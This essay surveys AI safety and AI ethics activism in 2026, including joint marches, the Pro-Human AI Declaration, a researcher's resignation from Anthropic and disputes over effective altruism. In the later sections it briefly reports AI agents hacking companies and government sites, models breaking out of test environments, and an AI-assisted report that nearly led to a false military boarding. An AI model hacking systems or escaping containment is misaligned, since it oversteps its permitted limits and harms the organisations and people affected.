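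The funding imbalance can strain an alliance even if neither side took money from the other. In a joint campaign, one partner could pay for all the staff, polling and advertisements, while the other supplied credibility with unions and civil rights groups. Gebru and her colleagues, who already object to safety donors' influence on universities, would have good reason to ask who controlled the budget. But Manifund lists liability laws and labelling requirements among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, one of the safety movement's longest-standing donors. Many ethics groups also want these measures, and Tallinn's money could help pay for a campaign if they would accept it.

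## Joint marches and declarations in 2026

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new British group called Pull the Plug marched together through London. This took more cooperation than opposing the federal ban on state AI laws, for which groups only had to sign the same letter. Four days after the march, the Future of Life Institute published a declaration on AI with the support of trade unions, churches and conservative broadcasters. Safety campaigners helped to organise both, but most of their new allies had not been part of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics activists, and the best-known AI ethics institutes did not sign the declaration.

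### The London march

Pull the Plug was only a few months old. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, its founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. The group writes in its *About Us* that it is not "anti-AI". It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. PauseAI's British branch, in *One year of PauseAI UK*, describes its partner, Pull the Plug, as "focused on the existing harms of AI". The march therefore brought together the two sets of concerns, though Pull the Plug's founders were not AI ethics researchers. A third group, Mad Youth Organise, also helped, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026).

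The organisers used several names for the event. PauseAI first invited people to an "AI Safety March", and a later copy of the invitation was titled "March Against the Machines". In its review of the year, PauseAI UK went back to calling it the "March for AI Safety".

In both versions of the invitation, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support "a pause in principle". This meant promising to stop if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. It was a much smaller demand than the one in the 2023 pause letter, because no company would have to stop alone.

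The marchers walked from OpenAI's office near King's Cross past Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Transformer estimated a peak of 300 people, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which no other account supports. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. PauseAI's previous London protest, in the summer of 2025, had attracted a few dozen people.

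The speakers raised different concerns. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, also warned about autonomous weapons and argued that states could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time.

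The marchers' worries were just as varied. One of three picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. A computing graduate doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe but feared ending up as a paperclip, a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Many others mentioned data centres and their water use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had been in the headlines all week, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it hadn't been following it. This is decent evidence that the organisers had reached people who don't normally pay attention to AI companies.

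PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd outside DeepMind, "We do not agree on everything," but said that everyone there had reached the same conclusion: "slow down". Supporters of that demand could want an international treaty, a licensing scheme or a rule about training data. They did not have to say how long the slowdown should last or what should end it, the questions that divide Torres from MIRI. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that present harms and possible future ones "don't have to be played out against each other".

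The day ended with an "assembly", where people sat in small groups to discuss their fears about AI. The organisers welcomed respectful disagreement, and the groups didn't have to agree on a political programme. One participant who feared extinction wrote that their table had divided evenly, with three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table said they could all agree only that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. Unlike the binding assemblies that Pull the Plug wants, this one consisted entirely of people who had chosen to come to a protest, so it couldn't represent the public.

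PauseAI UK judged the march a "great success" in building a coalition, but two participants who blogged about it were less happy. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained of "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers", disliked the "doomer" talk about AGI, and thought it the worst possible basis for a popular front. Bender and Hanna object to extinction warnings on much the same grounds. The participant who feared extinction had the opposite complaint, that the speeches amounted to a generic left-wing attack on big technology companies, and was reluctant to attend another joint march. Two blog posts can't show what 300 people felt, but they do suggest that people can march together without finding each other's arguments any more convincing.

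### Stop the AI Race

At the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco, held on a Saturday in March, protesters made almost the same demand as PauseAI did in London. They gathered outside Anthropic's office and asked company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else did. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, organised the protest, and Nate Soares and Holly Elmore spoke.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign called for a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", an in-joke about the OpenAI board's explanation for firing Altman in 2023. The London crowd was more varied, which the demands can't explain because they were nearly the same at both protests. It seems more likely that the London crowd was more varied because the co-organisers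 there brought their own supporters and speakers, although the cities differ in many other ways.

The Transformer article appeared after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house on 10 April. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, while many people with no connection to the safety movement cheered it on social media. The article argued that such violence may have been foreseeable, because the movement had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics. A single attack is not enough evidence to tell whether such a coalition would have prevented it.

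The case for recruiting ordinary people doesn't depend on the attack. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety campaigners would never match the industry's money and influence on their own, and that organisers should put the people most affected at the centre because they "are going to fight the hardest". The Transformer article's examples include graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi. AI ethics researchers have studied people in these situations for years, but the article proposes that safety campaigners approach these people directly, and it doesn't mention DAIR or AI Now as possible partners.

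Safety experts have also criticized their own field in ways that Gebru might agree with. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts two years earlier, common complaints were that the field was too theoretical and too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change, "you might think that something was going wrong".

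Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a popular movement because he thinks that, if badly run, it could ruin the safety side's best assets, which are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He also expects that a campaign that took on every issue would end up dropping extinction, because the causes that draw a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, replied that safety campaigners need to "take side roads to get to the destination", since the direct route has got them nowhere. Extinction may have little prominence to lose, as it came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, but Leicht's concern is still reasonable. According to the same participant, the final summary at the London assembly mentioned extinction first and then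 listed many other things.

### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for

The Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the participants wrote it in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The participants included faith groups, unions, progressive campaigners and conservatives. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told The Verge (2026) that leaving out the AI industry was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests come to dominate similar meetings. This was a change from 2023, when Musk's signature drew much attention to the institute's pause letter.

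The 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) fall under five headings:

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | A conditional ban on superintelligence; off-switches; no systems that copy or improve themselves |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies or bailouts; democratic support for major changes to work |
| Protecting the human experience | Tests of chatbots for harm to mental health; labels on AI content; no emotional exploitation of children |
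| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; a right to remove personal data from training sets |
| Responsibility and accountability | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for executives in some cases; independent safety standards |

The ban on superintelligence repeats the conditions of the institute's Statement on Superintelligence from the previous October. Most of the other principles would fit in an AI ethics manifesto, and several address the complaints about corporate power and data that Gebru and her co-authors made in 2023.

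Some of the language is even closer to the TESCREAL critique. The signatories warn in the preamble that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". In the institute's press release, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Apart from the mention of families, both statements resemble Torres's own criticism, although the publisher was an organisation that Torres had listed among longtermism's main institutions.

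The change of language doesn't settle the argument about motives. The ban is still conditional, so Torres's objection to conditional bans also applies to it. One principle is that AI development must not "severely limit humanity's future options", which longtermists would recognise as one of their own concerns.

The principles also omit any mention of racial or sexual discrimination, facial recognition, the low-paid workers who label data, or the energy and water that data centres use, all of which are central to the work of Gebru and many of her colleagues. An ethics campaigner could agree with nearly every line of the declaration, even though it leaves out their field's best-known findings.

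### Who signed and who didn't

The signatories included safety groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual, as did Elmore and Tallinn. The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, signed for labour. The religious signatories included the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The civil society groups Public Citizen, Common Cause and TechEquity also signed. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

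The full list is less impressive than its length suggests, since it also contains a travel agency, a sports photography website and many one-person companies. Notable lesser-known signatories include Effective Altruism Estonia; Globaia, which had published the general reader's guide to the TESCREAL paper; and Remmelt Ellen, Torres's friend at AI Safety Camp.

In May 2026, the list of signatories did not include DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society or the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Gebru, Bender, Hanna and Torres were not among the individual signatories. The list doesn't show whether anyone had asked them to sign.

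Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, is the clearest exception. In 2023 she responded to Hinton's warnings by saying that people could simply unplug the servers. In 2026 she signed a declaration that calls for a ban on superintelligence and says that AI systems must not be able to resist shutdown. She may have signed because of its principles on monopoly and privacy, but evidently neither the rest of the declaration nor the signature of MIRI's chief executive deterred her. The legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which opposes police surveillance, also signed.

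The ethics institutes had their own coalition. In 2025 the AI Now Institute gathered support from DAIR, Data & Society, privacy campaigners, environmental groups and disability rights organisations for a joint statement. Two of the statement's supporters, the Economic Security Project and the Demand Progress Education Fund, later signed the Pro-Human Declaration. Demand Progress had also organised the letters that brought DAIR and Encode together against the ban on state AI laws. Campaign groups that work on many issues therefore connect the two networks, even where the AI specialists don't sign each other's statements.

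Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate power, belongs to AI Now's coalition and runs a public petition for the declaration. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens by saying that billionaires like Musk and Altman are "treating the entire world as a laboratory". Toscano had recommended the same principles as a defence of the family. Letting each group promote the declaration to its own supporters is a sensible way to collect signatures, but a progressive who signs Ekō's petition and an evangelical who follows Toscano may not discover how little else they agree on until somebody drafts a law. The Future of Life Institute had the money to reach many more people, and in February it had begun an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million.

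### A coalition of more than 50 organisations

A more permanent alliance followed on 15 September, when Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of organisations from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and campaigning. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, who also founded Project Liberty. Both organisations sit on the steering committee with the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio built his reputation.

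This coalition resembles the declaration mainly in its title. Its members plan to coordinate policy, test campaign messages, work with countries other than the United States and China, create demand for better AI products, and design a "Pro-Human AI Stack", the layers of technology needed for safe, open and fair AI. Their plans include neither a pause nor a ban on superintelligence. The project suits investors and think tanks better than people who want AI stopped.

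The coalition's members include AI Safety Asia, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council and Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League are again absent. Rotenberg's group also signed the declaration, and he had already signed the 2023 pause letter, so its membership continues an existing alliance and doesn't show that the coalition won over anyone who had stayed away before.

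### Data centres and the later marches

More newcomers have joined the movement through campaigns against data centres than through any argument about superintelligence. Global Action Plan, an environmental group that supported the London march, coordinated several protests against data centres around Britain on the same weekend. Pull the Plug has since assigned one of its campaigners to help local groups that oppose data centres.

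Some of those groups came to London on 5 December for a second March Against the Machines. Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) describes 35 people who travelled by coach from north Devon. They oppose a huge data centre and battery store that XLinks wants to build near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about water after a severe drought. XLinks says its cooling system would recirculate water and wouldn't drain local supplies, but she told the newspaper that it would still need billions of litres in an extremely dry year. Hajera, from the campaign group Nijjor Manush, spoke against a data centre planned for the old Truman Brewery in Brick Lane, east London, in a borough with a severe housing shortage.

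None of these objections depends on what the data centre's computers would do. If XLinks built the centre in another county, the Devon campaigners would have won without setting AI developers back. Such protests help safety campaigners meet people more than they help slow down AI. But the two groups share a complaint about consent. Paul, another of the Devon campaigners, said there had been "no genuine consultation", and Sherman makes nearly the same complaint about the companies' race to build AI that they can't control. The binding assemblies that Pull the Plug demands would give both groups a say, though either might dislike the result.

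Warnings of extinction were meanwhile drawing people to PauseAI. In September, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Britain within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a widely reported warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by 2030. The group's first British protest, in 2023, drew two people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that about 1,000 attended a PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI on 21 November, more than three times the peak attendance at the joint march in February. McCoy had told Transformer in the spring that conversations about extinction would not "get hundreds of people to show up to a protest". By November that no longer looked right, and PauseAI had less need of partners to draw a crowd.

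The December march took place two weeks after PauseAI's rally and had different organisers. Mills names them as Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion but doesn't explain why the events were separate. Hundreds of people followed giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* discussed surveillance, stolen copyright, the climate, and harm to women, racialised people and trans people, and invited supporters to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. It didn't mention extinction, although some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us".

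Pull the Plug's appeal for December was closer to the concerns of AI ethics than anything in the Pro-Human Declaration, but the group's founders came from film and climate activism, and the people on the coach from Devon came because of a building site. The year's alliances mostly recruited people like them, along with actors, teachers and evangelicals, and did much less to reconcile the researchers who had been arguing since 2020. The recruits don't necessarily adopt their new allies' priorities. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. When politicians bring up data centres, the branch's volunteers try to steer the conversation back to extinction.

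## The dispute over motives in autumn 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on Twitter that he had left Anthropic, and that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. His resignation made human extinction mainstream news, and PauseAI's British sign-ups surged the same month. In the ten weeks after his announcement, Torres, the Trump administration and a writer in a safety organisation's magazine all attacked effective altruism, for reasons that partly contradict one another.

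### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the posts had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) calculated that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received.

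Senior people at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger also put the chance of extinction this decade at more than 10%, according to paddo. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with far more of Coxon's case than he rejected, but he published a plan for Anthropic to keep building.

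Bender and Hanna's argument that extinction warnings help sell AI fits Amodei better than Coxon. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and he left two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026). Anthropic gave up nothing comparable when Amodei agreed, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may well be frightened, but a critic has good reason to judge him by that plan.

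AI researchers had resigned over safety before without causing anything like this. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributes the difference to two events that had led people outside the industry to think they should pay attention to AI. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had produced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lambert regards mass extinction as one of the most extreme views of the risk, and was struck that it was the one that reached these people.

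### Whether anyone planned the publicity

On 23 September Torres published *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), which attributes the attention to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among "TESCREAL folks" and links to a Wall Street Journal article as evidence. By then *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times, 2026) had called Coxon the face of AI safety.

The longest version of this accusation came from Ben Goertzel, whom Torres has criticised for years and whose modern cosmism supplied the C in TESCREAL. Goertzel wrote that he had taken the story at face value until his son looked into it. He concluded in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that Coxon was a long-standing believer in AI doom who had entered the industry and then chosen when to act.

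Goertzel's evidence is mostly about Coxon's past. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which also funds much of the AI safety field. Goertzel admits the figure is "online gossip at this point", since the records confirming it no longer seem to be public. He also points out that 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers organisation, has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Even so, he thinks Coxon's fear is "heartfelt".

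A day after Torres's article, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) made the more specific claim, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm called DEY, which represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Lambert, writing two days after the resignation, thought Coxon had been "totally unaware" of what was coming.

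These accounts can be reconciled, because a publicist could have prepared a few interviews and still been astonished by 100 million readers. Coxon's resignation, the size of the audience and his colleagues' agreement are well established. The scholarship and fellowship, if the reports are right, suggest that he was worried about AI before he helped to build it, but they don't show that anyone told him when to leave. An advance booking for Soares would be the best evidence that other people knew about the resignation beforehand, but the report of it comes from a single anonymous source.

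If Coxon did have a publicist and denied it, people can fairly hold the denial against him. Coordination alone is weak grounds for complaint. Demand Progress coordinated the 2025 letters against the ban on state AI laws, and that didn't make the letters any less honest.

It is also unclear who "TESCREAL folks" are. In a 15 September tweet that Torres reproduces in the article, a TESCREAList is "just someone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview". This definition is looser than either one in the 2023 Truthdig article. Under it, Goertzel and the people he accuses could all be TESCREALists, and it would be hard to say what they had coordinated.

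### The argument that "safe" AI would end the human species

Most of Torres's article is about the word "safety" and would matter even if Coxon had never resigned. Torres argues that the field's ultimate aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist", roughly as follows:

1. Early transhumanists wanted to re-engineer humanity, become a new posthuman species and build giant computers to run simulations full of trillions of people. They needed extremely powerful technology to do it.
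2. They realised that the same technology could kill everyone, through malice or by accident. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoriums on whole fields of research, but that would have meant giving up the posthuman future.
3. In 2002 Bostrom defined existential risk so that it covers anything that prevents this future. Never building the technology is then a catastrophe too.
4. Superintelligence came to matter most, because it could solve every other engineering problem and because it was the most dangerous technology of all.
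5. Alignment means ensuring that a superintelligence doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. Given Bostrom's definition, an aligned superintelligence is one that brings about the posthuman future.
6. That future has no lasting place for our species, so even a "safe" superintelligence would lead to our extinction.

The critique's history is sound. Torres did not invent the connection between transhumanism and existential risk, since Bostrom's 2002 paper lists futures in which people survive but never become posthuman as one kind of existential disaster.

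The argument goes wrong at the fifth step. Even if an existential catastrophe is any failure to reach a posthuman future, a superintelligence that doesn't cause the failure needn't prevent it. It might cure diseases for a thousand years while people decide, for reasons of their own, to stay as they are. To get from "doesn't cause a catastrophe" to "brings about utopia", Torres needs the further premise that the builders will tell the machine to create one.

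The definition is also only one of several in use, and the conclusion changes with it:

| The catastrophe to avoid | What an aligned system does | Does success end the human species? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity never reaches a posthuman future | Helps to create that future, on Torres's reading | Probably, if posthumans replace humans |
| AI kills the people now alive | Leaves them alive | No |
| People permanently lose control of AI | Lets people correct it or switch it off | Only if those in control choose that |
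| AI pursues goals nobody gave it | Does what its designers or users intend | It depends on whose intentions count |

Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" belongs in the second row, as do most of the fears of people who join PauseAI. The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration went further and warned against replacing humanity at all. All of them can want an AI that doesn't kill anybody without changing their minds about posthumans.

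Torres allows for some of this by limiting the claim to the field's aims "as traditionally conceived" and telling readers that it needs an important qualification. With that limit, the claim fairly describes what Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped for when they started the field. It gives much less reason to distrust someone who took up the cause in September 2026 after reading Coxon's posts.

A better version of the argument appears in *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026), from 3 October. Torres says that if the AI companies, "run by TESCREAL extremists", built a safe superintelligence, human beings would probably lose power over their own future and eventually die out. This version doesn't depend on anyone's definition of existential risk. A machine that does what its owners want is dangerous if they want the wrong thing, and critics in AI ethics have for years been asking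 whose goals count. The argument therefore needs evidence about what particular executives would do with such a machine, which a history of transhumanism can't supply.

### Torres's call to shut the systems down

The October article is subtitled "It's past time to shut them all down, now." Yudkowsky used almost the same slogan in Time magazine in March 2023, when he called on the world to "shut it all down."

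They also use much of the same evidence. Torres lists break-ins by AI agents, beginning with the one at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents had also hacked Australian government sites and taken control of a German wiki, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had each broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Torres even agrees with Amodei that people could use AI to make "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might threaten the whole biosphere.

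Other items on the list come from the ethics side. Torres objects that Palantir collects data on individuals, that Claude and ChatGPT turn it into profiles, and that American forces have used Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran. According to CNN, the incident in the title involved an intelligence report, written partly by AI, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was entirely false, but armed Americans were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air. "World War III" is Torres's guess about what would have happened next. The incident would alarm both camps, those who fear runaway AI and those who think AI is too unreliable for generals to trust.

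The policies that Torres and the safety campaigners want have therefore become very similar. The day after Coxon's resignation, Senator Sanders promised a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and pointed out that even AI's builders admit the danger. PauseAI held its rally for a moratorium in November. Torres's demand is the strictest of these if it means switching off the models that people already use, since a pause on training would leave them running. Torres and MIRI still disagree about whether a ban should ever end. But Torres and the campaigners would all have to overcome opposition from the same companies first, and a bill with no end date would satisfy Torres for as long as it stayed in force.

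None of this has made Torres trust them. In the same month as the call for a shutdown, Torres announced in *Humor and Dread* (Torres, 2026) that they were talking with about 15 academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". The group had a small amount of starting money and wanted more. The institute might also publish Torres's book on the TESCREAL movement, which had been more or less finished since April but can't be published by Bloomsbury until spring 2028.

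By 9 November the institute still had no name or website. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) describes Torres's hope that the institute could influence the young progressives just elected to Congress by telling them about "the dangerous ideologies driving current efforts to build a Digital God". These are some of the politicians most likely to vote for a bill like Sanders's. The institute would strengthen the bill by persuading them that a pause should be permanent, but if it persuades them that the bill's other supporters secretly want posthumans, some may decline to support it, which would mainly help OpenAI and Anthropic. I'd guess that new members of Congress will find the ban easier to explain to voters than the meaning of TESCREAL.

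### Attacks on effective altruism from right and left

Republicans and their allies were making a similar accusation for the opposite purpose. On 14 September Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in The Free Press. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes" and compares the people warning of doom to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and makes everyone else obey. Much of this could have come from the TESCREAL paper, but Sankar objects that effective altruists want to restrict Americans' access to AI, while Torres wants to shut AI down.

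Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration also blamed effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. In 2016 Crawford had called the fear of superintelligence itself a distraction, but by 2026 people were using the word for attempts to shift attention from that fear to the beliefs of those who spread it.

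An argument about motives can serve either side because it does not address the danger itself. Sankar and Torres can agree that a rich and secretive network is behind the warnings, yet Sankar can conclude that AI companies need more freedom and Torres that they should close. This is awkward for ethics campaigners, because a progressive who repeats the case against effective altruism now risks helping an administration that is keen to win the AI race against China.

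On the left, Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, applied the TESCREAL critique to the whistleblowers. Wallens accepts that individual motives vary but argues that the whole industry has absorbed the TESCREAL ideologies, and asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. Coxon had already given one answer, that each company is trying to beat the other and its foreign competitors. That explains why a frightened company might carry on, but it doesn't excuse a company that fights laws that would stop all of them at once.

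In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) objected to the qualifications of the people warning about AI. Greenwood imagines a country that won't regulate drones or pay aviation engineers to study the risk of one hitting a passenger jet. Instead, it funds new graduates and "oddball drone bloggers" who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. This is a satirical version of the distraction argument, and it works well as a joke about who gets the grants. But the comparison to an imaginary threat was already out of date when it appeared, because AI models had broken out of their test environments that summer.

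### Connor Williams's article in AI Frontiers

On 19 November the magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, had launched the magazine in 2025. Effective altruism's largest funder had given the center a large grant, so the criticism came from an organisation that the movement had helped to build.

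Connor Williams complains that effective altruism has "grown too close to AI companies" and is "too open to handing the future to AI". Torres would agree with both complaints. The magazine lists "successionism", the view that AI should inherit the world from us, among the article's subjects. This view is close to what Torres calls pro-extinctionism. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had already argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

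The resemblance has limits. The magazine doesn't include eugenics or the Extropians among the subjects it lists. Williams's title assumes that somebody should stop the AI industry and says effective altruists are in no position to do it, whereas Gebru and Torres argue that effective altruists' ideas helped start the race. Williams also wants "humanists" to take the lead, which would keep a movement against superintelligence going under different people. An ethics campaigner who refuses to work with effective altruists could consider working with these humanists, although they might still disagree about how likely extinction is.

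Anthropic's planned sale of shares had made the complaint about money more urgent. Many of its staff have ties to effective altruism, and Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had predicted in September that the sale would bring the movement "billions and billions of dollars". Some of the wealth from the sale will probably go to organisations that study or evaluate AI companies. An evaluator whose donors own Anthropic shares has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently, whatever anyone involved thinks about posthumans. This conflict of interest is easier to check than the ideology because donations and shareholdings leave records.

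eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Amodei as a key figure in the early days of effective altruism and reports that he says he has no link to it. A New York Times profile published four days earlier had covered his involvement in both effective altruism and Rationalism. It says that in 2007 he excitedly told a friend at Princeton about Kurzweil's book on the singularity, the book that also converted Torres. Torres presented the profile under the heading "Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". The profile is good evidence of what influenced Amodei as a young man, but both it and his denial are weaker evidence of what he wants now.

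Some effective altruists had begun defending the movement before Williams's article appeared. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complained in October that the press and the Trump administration were judging the movement by its "loudest minority". Olvera, who attended the movement's 2017 conference, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that it has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly young children in poor countries. Olvera adds that effective altruists were the first big funders of the American campaign to build more housing, and that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't think AI will kill everyone.

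This is a strong answer to the claim that the movement consists of people predicting the apocalypse. It doesn't address Williams's objection, because a charity can hand out mosquito nets in Malawi while its richest donors hold shares in an AI company. The two criticisms also have different remedies. Effective altruists could calm the White House by talking less about extinction, but Williams would want them to cut their ties to AI companies and oppose those companies more openly.

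### The factions in late 2026

By this point, "AI safety against AI ethics" described the argument poorly. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions for NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two sides. Its illustration shows Gebru with Amodei, Hinton, Steve Bannon, the researcher Fei-Fei Li and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The table shows where some of the main figures stand, based on what they have said and signed since 2023.

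| Who | View of extinction warnings | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Bender and Hanna | Hype that hides present harms | Accountable companies, consent for data, fair pay for data workers |
| Torres | The danger is real, but many of those warning of it want posthumans | A permanent ban |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence would kill everyone | A worldwide ban until people know how to build it safely |
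| Amodei | Largely right | To keep building, with more attention to safety |
| The Trump administration and Sankar | Effective altruist alarmism | American leadership in AI |
| Bannon | Serious enough to justify a ban | A ban until it is safe and the public agrees |
| Williams | Effective altruists are too compromised to act on them | Humanists in the lead |

Some people in AI ethics reject the terms of this argument. Loi and colleagues complained in a 2025 piece for AlgorithmWatch that extreme optimists and pessimists were driving the debate, and that both distracted from holding today's developers to account. Coxon's resignation made the pessimists much more prominent but did not address that complaint.

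The table also separates Gebru from Torres, although they wrote the critique together. If Congress permanently banned superintelligence, Torres would have achieved their main campaign goal, but the Kenyan data workers whose low pay Gebru has criticised would still earn the same.
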